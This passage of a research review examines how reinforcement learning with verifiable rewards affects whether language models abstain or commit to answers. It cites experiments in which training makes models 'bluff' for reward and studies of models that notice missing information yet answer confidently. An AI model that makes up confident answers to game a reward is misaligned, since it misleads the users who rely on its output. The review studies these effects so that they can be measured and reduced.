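| 2 | 1.07 | 2 of 2 survived | 1 of 1 survived |
| 3 | 0.92 | 3 runs ended at 20–47% | 3 of 3 collapsed, to 0–0.2% |

In the four runs with the checker at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before it recovered. Meanwhile, the checker continued to reward only valid attempts, and the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.865, which raised the current ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. The lottery rewarded attempts the same whether or not they were valid, so the reward did not favour better attempts, and bluffs replaced them. Just below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether attempts improve enough before bluffs replace them. At 0.93, the two runs with the checker looked alike for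 30 steps and then ended differently.

This complicates the choice of a control run. A random reward with the same starting average matches the verifier for only a few steps, after which the incentives in the two runs differ. The starting checkpoint also matters. At one payoff ratio, the model for the deeper puzzles survived in none of three runs, but after a preliminary phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, it survived in all three. Two teams could therefore use the same reward on different checkpoints and report opposite effects.

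### How training on one kind of problem moves another

The comparison of $pr$ with $b$ considers only the buggy programs. The training set also contains correct ones, on which "correct" is the right answer, and each update on those makes "correct" a little more likely everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to raise honesty includes this effect:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa.$$

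The correct programs enter through the extra term,

$$\kappa = \frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}.$$

The payoffs $r$ and $b$ are the same as before. The other symbols are easiest to read for the code task:

- $h_i$ is the probability that the model calls program $i$ buggy. The product $h_i(1-h_i)$ is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same verdict. It serves as a weight, because a group of identical verdicts gives GRPO nothing to compare.
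- $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of attempts on buggy programs, averaged with those weights.
- $W_t$ is the sum of the weights over the buggy programs, and $W_o$ is the sum over the correct ones.
- $c$ is the amount by which the wrong verdict on a correct program pays less than the right one, on average.
- $s$ is the coupling. It compares how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one with how far an update on another buggy program would move it.

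$\kappa$ is the push that buggy programs receive from training on correct programs, relative to the push they receive from training on buggy ones. To get $s$, Bottman and Oblomkov computed gradients, the directions in which each item would move the model's parameters, and measured how well they line up. For the depth-2 puzzles, $s$ was 1.03 before training. An update moved the verdict on both kinds of puzzle almost equally, as if training shifted a single overall leaning between "follows" and "doesn't follow" for every puzzle at once.

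As the model settles on the correct programs, their weights and $\kappa$ both shrink. In runs slightly above the threshold, honesty therefore falls before it rises again. On the depth-2 puzzles at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, it fell from 99% to 84–94% and then rose to 94–98%.

In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter code model at a ratio of 1.25 on buggy programs alone. By step 10 it recognised 92% of the buggy programs in a separate test set, compared with 26% when the training included correct programs. Before training it had judged 80% of the correct programs to be correct, but by step 30 it judged none of them to be.

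In that run, the model received no reward of any kind on correct programs, yet its verdict on them still reversed. This is the study's closest result to the worry about RLVR, in which a model practises only on questions that have an answer and then meets requests that don't. But it comes from a single run, and the correct and buggy programs differ by only one small edit. A request for advice looks much less like an exam question than a buggy function looks like its correct version, so the example probably overstates how much a habit learned on one would carry over to the other.

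The coupling also works in reverse, which limits how much rewarding the honest verdict helps. For both code models, the measured gradients predicted that above a ratio of about 2.2, the push from buggy programs would start to spill over onto correct ones. After 100 steps at a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, close to their starting rates of 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, although they now caught 93% and 87% of the bugs. Each figure comes from one training run.

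A collapsed model may still represent internally which goals follow. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the depth-2 model's internal activations to tell which goals followed. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of the model. Given one puzzle whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, even though the models now answered "follows" almost regardless of the puzzle. If commitment on open-ended requests rose in the same way, the model might still represent which requests call for a definite answer.

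### Answers that converge, and answers that settle early

Other studies have measured what RLVR does to the answers themselves, on tasks where one answer is right. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses to each of a set of mathematics questions, before and after training, and looked at how the final answers were spread. If a fraction $p_j$ of the responses gives answer $j$, the answer-level entropy is

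$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

Answer entropy, which is zero when all 32 responses agree, fell in every comparison of a model before and after RLVR. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long RLVR run, it dropped from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. For the larger DAPO-32B, it dropped from 1.61 to 0.61 while accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.61 corresponds to five equally likely answers, and 0.61 to fewer than two.

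Part of the fall in entropy reflects the gain in accuracy, since responses that reach the right answer also agree with each other. Wu and colleagues note that concentration is useful when there is one correct answer. Entropy also doesn't measure how often a model commits to an answer. A model that gave exactly one answer in each response would have a commitment rate of 100% before and after training, however much its entropy fell.

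More surprisingly, the wording can become less predictable while the answers converge. Entropy measured at each choice of the next token rose for both ProRL (from 0.44 to 0.52) and DAPO-32B (from 0.18 to 0.29). Two other families of models became less varied in both wording and answers. A team that measured only how varied the text was could therefore miss that the model's answers were converging.

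Concentrating on fewer answers can make a model miss correct ones, even on checkable questions. With at least a thousand attempts per question, a second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The training data alone doesn't explain such losses. Wu and colleagues gave one 7-billion-parameter model either supervised training or RLVR on the same mathematics dataset. With 256 attempts per question, the model solved at least as many questions as before on all six benchmarks after supervised training, but fewer on four of them after RLVR.

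A model can also commit to an answer too early within a single response. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning at regular points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an immediate answer each time. If the answers at the early cuts already match the final one, the reasoning after them probably did little to produce it. The right-or-wrong reward cannot penalise this because it depends only on the final answer.

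Gai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, the model must use 467, 55 and 524 to reach 936, which it can do with $(467 + 524) - 55$. At some checkpoints the model had stopped reasoning and wrote only the equation. When prompted to explain its thinking, one such model solved 59 of 100 problems, and an automatic monitor found 169 flaws in its explanations. A normally trained model that still reasoned at length solved 98, with 2 flaws. Both models were trained with the same kind of reward, so this training can lead to premature answers but does not always do so.

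Gai and colleagues then added a penalty for confidence that comes too early. It weights the success rate at six cuts by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, so a steady rise gives a strongly negative score and a constant rate gives zero. On the harder Countdown problems, the average score was −0.018 and accuracy was 19.1% after ordinary GRPO, compared with −0.298 and 61.1% with the penalty. The scores exaggerate the difference in how early the models commit to an answer, because a response that never reaches the right answer scores zero, the same as one that has it from the start, and most responses after ordinary GRPO were wrong. The accuracy gain is harder to dismiss, because accuracy still rose by 24 points when they applied the penalty only to responses that ended correctly.

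They attribute early answers on hard problems to a shortage of alternatives. If the starting model rarely reasons its way to a correct answer, the reward has little gradual reasoning to reinforce. Early answers also have other sources, since among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones settled on answers earlier even before any reinforcement learning.

### Requests that earn no reward

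The expected-reward argument applies only to prompts that a verifier scores. It does not cover a request for advice about the web page, because no reward depends on the response. If RLVR changes that response, it must do so by changing parameters that the model also uses to answer the training questions.

Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis suggests what this would depend on. Let $x_j$ be the log-odds of one of two behaviours on item $j$. To first order, a training step changes it by

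$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i\,\langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $P_i$ is the push from training item $i$, and the angle brackets measure how well the gradients of the two items line up. Item $j$ doesn't have to be in the training set. It could in principle be an open-ended request, with commitment as the behaviour. Gradients that line up would carry the habit over, and unrelated ones would leave the request alone.

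The push $P_i$ is proportional to $h_i(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is now the chance that the model commits on a training question. In the invented example of the 200 pairs, commitment on the checkable versions rose from 80% to 96%, so $h_i(1-h_i)$ fell from 0.16 to about 0.04. Most of the push would come early, from questions where the model still hedged. A model that already committed on every training question would pass on almost no push.

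This extension is speculative. Bottman and Oblomkov's fine-tuned models give their verdict at the very start of the response, so one early choice can represent the whole behaviour. In a page of advice, commitment is spread over many sentences. The formula also covers only one small training step, while a real run takes thousands, and the gradients change along the way.

The model might also learn to distinguish exam-like questions from open-ended requests. Kalai and colleagues remark that people guess more in exams than in everyday life, and they propose writing the scoring rule into each question so that models can make the same distinction. RLVR prompts already contain exam-like cues, such as the instruction to put the answer in a box. A model could learn to commit only when it gets that instruction, or it could learn to commit in general. Both habits earn the same reward during training,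 so we can distinguish them only by testing the model on requests that the verifier never scored.

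## Released models on answerable and unanswerable versions of one problem

The broadest evidence on how released models handle unanswerable questions comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 20 models on 20 datasets that, by its count, contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In some, a necessary fact is missing or the user's intent is unclear. Others rest on a false premise, ask about something nobody knows, depend on personal opinion, or concern events too recent for the model to have learned about. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, which show whether a model declines too often.

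### Deleting the context

Kirichenko and colleagues built three of the datasets themselves, and these come close to the paired design. They are GSM8K-Abstain (school arithmetic), GPQA-Abstain (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Math-Abstain (school and college mathematics), each built from the public test it is named after. They used a text-matching rule to select problems that give context before the final question. Each dataset contains the original problems and a copy of each with everything before the question deleted.

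In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, so the total is 3 bolts. The unanswerable version keeps only the question, "How many bolts in total does it take?" Given this version, s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, answered 1,000,000. Its written reasoning referred to a nonexistent earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge.

An LLM judge, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, marked each response as an abstention or not. The definition is broad. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing fact, adding a caveat and setting out several readings all count, so the remaining responses are, near enough, the ones that commit. Let $n_U$ be the number of unanswerable questions, $a_U$ the number of those on which the model abstains, and $a_A$ the number of answerable questions on which it abstains. Then

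$$\text{recall} = \frac{a_U}{n_U}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a_U}{a_U + a_A}.$$

A model that abstains on 60 of 100 stripped questions and on 5 of the 100 originals has a recall of 60% and a precision of 60/65, or about 92%. Its commitment rate on the stripped questions is 40%.

Most models had a precision close to 1 on most datasets, so Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall. But a model that rarely abstains can easily reach high precision. If it abstained only once, on a stripped question, its precision would be 1.

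### Lower recall in reasoning models

Two of the 20 models are reasoning models with a known starting point: s1.1 was made from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Averaged over all the datasets, s1.1 had a recall of 43%, compared with 71% for the model it came from. R1 Distill had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for its starting model. But both reasoning models were more accurate than their starting models on answerable questions, s1.1 by 5 points and R1 Distill by 3.

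Kirichenko and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of 24%, but their averages are in percentage points (a drop of 28 for one model and 20 for the other). The relative drop is larger, since s1.1 abstained correctly about 39% less often than its predecessor and R1 Distill about 30% less often. The drop also appeared on the mathematics and science datasets, the fields where such models usually do best.

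OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model and almost as accurate as R1 Distill, but its recall was 66%, close to the 69% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has not said which model o1 started from, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its recall fell during training.

More reasoning did not generally improve recall. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), then forced a final answer. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, but recall stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on a separate set of arithmetic problems with missing facts. R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on the two multiple-choice sets. On the arithmetic, it often stopped before reaching even the lowest limit, so the limits had little effect. For o1, they could change only the reasoning-effort setting. Its recall on the science questions was 63% at low effort,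 78% at medium and 60% at high, and hardly changed on the other two sets. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a more consistent effect in the newer GPT-5.4, which abstained less at higher reasoning settings when given impossible or ambiguous instructions for a robot.

The models often detect that information is missing. One stripped question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, and offers four speeds. The reasoning from s1.1 notes several times that the ladder's length is not given. The model then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the options, and answered B without a caveat. When the judge was given the reasoning as well as the answer, it counted more abstentions but with lower precision, because the reasoning also contains doubts about answerable questions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under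 Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores detecting the gap separately from abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues recovered some of the lost abstentions with a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. It told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified, and to choose an option only if the question was well specified. Recall rose for both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision. The researchers regard the prompt as a practical aid that does not fix the underlying weakness. But a prompt cannot give a model much new ability to spot a missing fact, so at least part of the low recall must come from a default way of responding, which training could have shifted without removing the ability.

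### Which stage of training lowers abstention

R1 Distill and s1.1 learned to reason through supervised training on reasoning written by other models, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so the 24-point drop does not measure the effect of RLVR. The two models may have copied a behavior that RLVR produced in those other models, a possibility that also complicates the comparison by Tu and colleagues. They may also have learned something else, such as a tendency to end every long piece of reasoning with an answer.

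The Tülu 3 models of Lambert and colleagues come closer, because the developers published a checkpoint after every stage. From a Llama 3.1 base model, they first ran supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. RLVR on mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints came last. Kirichenko and colleagues tested every checkpoint at two sizes, with these average recalls:

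| Checkpoint | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| After DPO | 53% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 66% |

Recall fell by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one during RLVR. These declines fit the worry about training on checkable answers, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clearly right answers may also affect how models handle questions that have no right answer. But in both models the decline was less than a tenth of the average drop in R1 Distill and s1.1, and much smaller than the 10-point gain from DPO, the stage just before. After all three stages, both Tülu models abstained more reliably than the base models they came from.

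In one scenario, questions with missing context, post-training left recall below the base model's. The averages don't show this decline, and the scenario includes the three derived datasets. Recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any verifier was involved. Kirichenko and colleagues point to the training data, which seem to contain few prompts of this kind. In most other scenarios, recall tended to rise through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. So RLVR did not cause this pipeline's largest drop in recall on the questions most like the matched versions of the paired design.

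It is hard to tell what caused even the small fall in the last row. Each model size had only one RLVR run, and there was no control run with a different reward. Chang and colleagues found differences of tens of points between runs that varied only in random seed, although they measured answer format, not abstention. The Tülu training data also included the training portion of CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline or question, and AbstentionBench includes other CoCoNot questions. Some of the earlier gain may therefore come from training on similar examples, and any further training without them might reverse a little of it.

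*Stick to What You Know* (2026) checked the factual claims of a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct, after each of the same three stages, and found a different pattern. DPO raised both the number of supported claims and the number of refusals, and RLVR then raised the share of claims that the evidence supported. The two results are compatible, because a model can become more accurate on facts and still answer a defective question. But they count against the view that RLVR makes a model less reliable in every respect.

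*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-following variants from six model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the questions came from AbstentionBench. The rest were arithmetic problems and the unanswerable versions that Li et al. (2025) made for *QuestBench* by removing a single fact from each problem, a subtler change than removing the whole context. The prompt for the reasoning models included a warning that information might be missing.

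The reasoning models still did worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-following variants did better at abstaining in four of the six families. The difference between the two patterns was 1.67 in log-odds (95% interval 1.54 to 1.80), or slightly more than a fivefold change in the odds. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the reasoning training caused the gap. Their comparison supports a broad claim of that sort, but the reasoning models were trained with different recipes. One of the six is a smaller R1 Distill model, which again had no RLVR of its own.

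They also asked people to sort 24 of the questions into "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". The 83 participants in the analysis did this well, and took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions, although the first quarter of the reasoning was enough to identify the gap. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the people. The people had some advantage, because they saw examples of both kinds and had a button for each, while the models had to object unprompted.

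### Models from 2026

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests eight current models, all newer than GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. It uses two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research papers on the Arctic, and both versions include an option to abstain. One version offers the right answer and three wrong ones, and the other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Each model answered each version three times at high reasoning effort. The table gives the share of responses in which the model abstained.

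| Model | Right answer listed | Right answer replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

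Every model abstained more often when the right answer was missing, by 5.05 points on average, but only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models. Abstention rates differed far more between models than between the two versions of the problem. Sol and Astra come from the same company, yet one almost never abstains and the other usually does.

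Wilcox and colleagues score an abstention as false whenever the right answer was on the list. Many of Astra's abstentions were probably sensible, since the published figures imply that it was correct about 90% of the time when it answered a question with the right option present. Sol answered nearly everything and was correct on about 58%. The models had no access to the papers, and without knowledge of the finding, a model cannot determine whether the options include it. The small average change therefore partly measures the models' knowledge of the Arctic.

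Sol still seems simply to commit to an answer. After allowing for lucky guesses among four options, its score of 58% suggests that it knew the answer to roughly four questions in ten. When the correct option was removed, Sol chose a wrong one in about 98% of its responses. Abstention rates on the two versions are much easier to interpret here than precision and recall. With equal numbers of both versions, Sol's precision is above 90%, although its recall is only 2%. Astra's recall is 74%, but its precision is 54%, barely better than abstaining at random.

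Neither rate shows how a model came to behave this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the checkpoints from before these models' reinforcement learning, so an outside team cannot measure how the models behaved before it. No expert checked the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues do not know how many contain errors.

Another matched comparison, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), uses requests for long reports, which are closer to open-ended work. Wen and colleagues looked at conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a model that searches for sources and uses them to write a report. The junior researchers later reformulated 203 of their first requests, 176 of which had lacked information that appeared in the final version. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or population, followed by a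 precise technical term and then a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues removed or blurred the same kinds of information in requests from three existing benchmarks to produce 886 fully underspecified versions.

They tested three agents, one of them GPT-5.4 with search tools. On the underspecified requests, every agent most often wrote the report without showing that it had noticed a gap. When an agent did notice one, it usually stated an assumption and carried on, and rarely asked the user. The reports covered less of what the complete request had called for, but their citations supported the claims about as well as they did for complete requests. *RealFin* (2026) describes models filling gaps in the same way on finance questions with a premise removed, often choosing a concrete option that the remaining facts did not support.

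How often the agents should have asked is less clear. A request without its time period may simply be a broader request, and the scores compare each report with a complete version of the request that the agent never saw. Both versions are also open-ended, so the comparison does not show how the agents treat a checkable question. One agent, DR Tulu, was trained by reinforcement learning with rubrics rather than a single right answer, so failing to ask is not limited to models trained with a plain verifier.

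### Defective questions and open ones

Unlike a question with its context deleted, most open-ended requests, such as the one about the web page, are not defective. A model may therefore achieve high recall on stripped questions by noticing that something is missing, a skill those requests don't require.

AbstentionBench's scoring blurs this further. The benchmark has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes, and its judge has only two labels for responses, so a flat "I don't know" earns the same credit as a careful answer under stated conditions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which trains models on problems with missing premises, sorts responses into five kinds: silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption, abstaining, answering conditionally, and asking for the fact. Those differences would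 decide whether a response to the web-page request was useful.

The original problems are public, so models may also have memorized their answers, which makes the results harder to interpret. In another problem that s1.1 failed, a man travels partly by train and partly by car, and the total distance is missing. The model answered 80 km/h for the train and 100 km/h for the car. That is wrong for any total distance, because the problem says that driving 200 km instead of taking the train adds half an hour, so the train must be faster. With a total of 600 km, the correct speeds are 100 km/h for the train and 80 km/h for the car. The model gave these two numbers swapped, which suggests a partly memorized textbook answer. Such a response is a commitment, but it doesn't show that the model would invent facts about a company it had never read about.

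Some questions in AbstentionBench are closer to ordinary open-ended requests. One asks who the most innovative contemporary inventor is. Qwen2.5 32B replied that this depends on the criteria and then described several candidates, which is helpful and also counts as an abstention. The question isn't missing any information, but a model that presented one name as fact would be overconfident. The benchmark has no checkable version of the question, such as which of two named inventors holds more patents, so we can't tell whether a model that names one inventor is responding to this question in particular or gives a single answer to every question.

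## Training experiments with unanswerable versions of a problem

To find out what the reward does, researchers have to run the training themselves and change only the problems or the reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this with four open models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained each model twice from the same starting point, once on ordinary competition mathematics and once with some of the problems made unanswerable.

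### Turning solvable problems into unsolvable ones

The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with known answers. Shi and colleagues asked o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to break each problem in one of five ways:

- Delete a key fact. Parents pledge 10 dollars for the first kilometre of a charity run and double the amount for each further kilometre, but the edited problem no longer gives the length of the race.
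- Make a fact vague. "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles".
- Make a condition impossible. A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes.
- Ask about something absent. Three children share marbles, and the question is how many a fourth child has.
- Cut the question. The last sentence shrinks to "How?"

o3-mini could leave a problem unchanged if no plausible edit existed. The resulting dataset is called SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits successful, so roughly one training item in eight was probably faulty. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), because it is often hard to tell whether an olympiad problem still has an answer. The test set contained 246 problems that people had verified.

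In one SUM problem, someone erases one number from a list of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The original says that the integers begin with 1, which makes the answer 7. The unanswerable version omits this, so four sets fit, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. After ordinary training, the model answered 37, on the assumption that there were 18 numbers. After training that included SUM, it answered "I don't know". Its stated reason, that infinitely many sets fit, was wrong, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

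Every question ended with an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer, and only that exact response counted as abstention. This criterion is much stricter than AbstentionBench's, which accepts a caveat. The instruction also meant that whenever a model made up an answer, it had been told it could abstain.

### Training on solvable problems alone

Shi and colleagues trained each model for 200 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network, rather than a group average, to estimate expected reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the problems from UMWP, a set of human-labelled unanswerable word problems. After training on solvable problems alone, it abstained on 8%. Abstention fell in all four models, and after training none of them abstained on more than 2% of the SUM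 test problems. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax.

The study's headline figure, a fall of more than 80%, is relative. Averaged over three unanswerable test sets, every model abstained about 20% of the time or less before training, so no average could have dropped by 80 percentage points. Training removed most of the little abstaining the models did. The study also has no run with a different reward on the same solvable problems, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the right-or-wrong reward from other effects of 200 steps of training on competition mathematics.

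*Ask, Condition or Abstain* offers a second look at training on solvable problems. Its Missing-Premise Benchmark has 274 problems, and people verified that each lacks something needed for a unique answer. GPT-5 sorts the responses by behaviour, and each kind has a score:

| Behaviour | Score on the benchmark | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 100 | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the unknown, such as a formula | 75 | 0.6 |
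| Abstains | 50 | 0.3 |
| Answers under an openly stated assumption | 25 | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the premise | 0 | −1.0 |

The top three count as acceptable. Human annotators checked sampled responses from two models and agreed with GPT-5's labels on about 98% of the responses from one model and about 95% from the other.

The study trained three models in several ways. One run used only solvable problems and rewarded correct answers. Another mixed in unanswerable problems and rewarded "I don't know" on them. A third used the graded rewards described above, with a premise missing from about 30% of the problems. The table shows the average benchmark score for each, and accuracy on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test in which every problem is solvable.

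| Model and test | Start | Correct answers only | "I don't know" rewarded | Graded rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, missing premises | 22.8 | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 83.7% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, missing premises | 29.2 | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 88.0% | 94.8% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, missing premises | 3.3 | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 |
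| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 80.4% | 84.2% | 83.3% | 81.4% |

Both Qwen models got much worse at handling missing premises when only correct answers earned reward, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' results. But the researchers had first given these two models supervised training on their own synthetic data, so part of the drop may be the loss of recently learned behaviour. The Llama model did not get this supervised training, and its score rose slightly. On UMWP it doubled, from 12.4 to 24.7. Shi and colleagues trained the same Llama model on solvable problems and found that it never abstained on UMWP afterwards. The two studies score responses differently, which may explain some of this gap, but the size of the effect clearly varies.

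On UMWP, training on correct answers lowered Qwen3-8B's behaviour score from 33.5 to 8.8. An abstention scores 50 points, so the trained model can have abstained on no more than about 18% of the problems. But when the researchers added Shi and colleagues' instruction to write "I don't know" and scored only whether the model said that it didn't know, the trained model got 74.1%, compared with 72.6% before training. On SUM problems, this score rose from 45.8% to 52.1%.

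A short reminder brought the abstentions back, so the training seems to have changed what Qwen3-8B does by default but left intact its ability to recognise a defective problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same with their system prompt. Shi and colleagues gave their Qwen2.5 models the same reminder, but those models still answered nearly everything. Qwen3-8B may have responded differently because it had supervised training before its reinforcement learning, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

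### Adding unanswerable problems to the mix

When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, most of their models changed substantially. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the run on solvable problems alone and the second from the run with 10% SUM. SelfAware is a set of 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

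| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstention, unanswerable questions* | | | | |
| UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| SUM test | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| *Accuracy, solvable problems* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
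| MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Olympiad problems | 25% → 23% | 25% → 23% | 23% → 22% | 11% → 9% |
| Minerva (undergraduate) | 24% → 22% | 23% → 19% | 17% → 17% | 17% → 19% |
| AMC 2023 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

Accuracy falls by 2 to 4 points on average. The largest drops are on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so a 10-point drop there equals four problems.

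The reward was still right or wrong. A correct answer to a solvable problem earned 1, "I don't know" on an unanswerable one earned 1, and everything else earned 0. Suppose that a problem has a defect with probability $q$, and that the model would solve it with probability $p$ if it were sound. Abstaining earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)\,p$, so abstaining is better when

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

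A model that could not recognise defects would have to assume that every problem's chance of being defective equals the share of SUM problems in the mix. With a share of 10%, it should abstain only on problems it would solve less than 11% of the time. With 30%, that limit is 43%, and with 50%, answering should never be better than abstaining. Three of the models abstained on at least 70% of the unanswerable problems after training with a 10% share, while their accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 2 to 5 points. Indiscriminate caution can't explain both results, so the models must have learned to recognise something about the edited problems. The formula also implies that models are most likely to abstain wrongly on hard but solvable problems, because even a slight suspicion of a defect is enough to make abstaining worthwhile.

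The share of SUM data needed to increase abstention varied by model. Using 1% made little difference to any of them. With 10%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's abstention rate barely changed on the mathematics tests, probably because the model almost never abstained initially and training can only reinforce responses that a model sometimes produces. With 30%, its average abstention rate reached about 90%. With 50%, average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

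On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of appropriate abstention was 30% before training, 8% after training on solvable problems and 85% when SUM problems were added to the training. Shi and colleagues say that the SUM problems restore appropriate abstention, but the final rate is far above the original one. This shows that rewarding abstention can teach a model to abstain much more, but not that the lack of such a reward caused the original loss. The two trained versions had the same starting model, template and number of steps, so these can't explain the gap between 8% and 85%. Automatic checking also doesn't by itself prevent a model from abstaining.

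The training experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues supports this last point. They started from four finished reasoning models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and trained them with GRPO on a mix in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. One run rewarded only correct outcomes, meaning right answers or justified abstentions. On the AbstentionBench questions, this reward raised the average recall of the three smaller models from 46% to 73% on subjective questions and false premises, and from 69% to 85% on the other unanswerable ones. Every training and test prompt included a warning that information might be missing, so the results may not hold for users who give no such warning. The study also didn't train any models on answerable questions alone, so it can't show what caused the starting models' weakness.

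### Rewards for noticing the gap and for asking

Training with the plain reward does not remove some bad habits, such as noticing a gap in a problem and continuing anyway. Before this training, the four models that Tsvilodub and colleagues used wrote an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned counterparts showed no clear difference in length, though the estimate was very uncertain.

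They designed a reward called SURE to discourage this. An LLM judge looks for the first sentence in the reasoning that says that something is missing. If that is sentence $k$ of $n$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where accuracy is 1 for a right outcome and 0 for a wrong one. The last term disappears if the judge finds no such sentence in the first 1,000 tokens.

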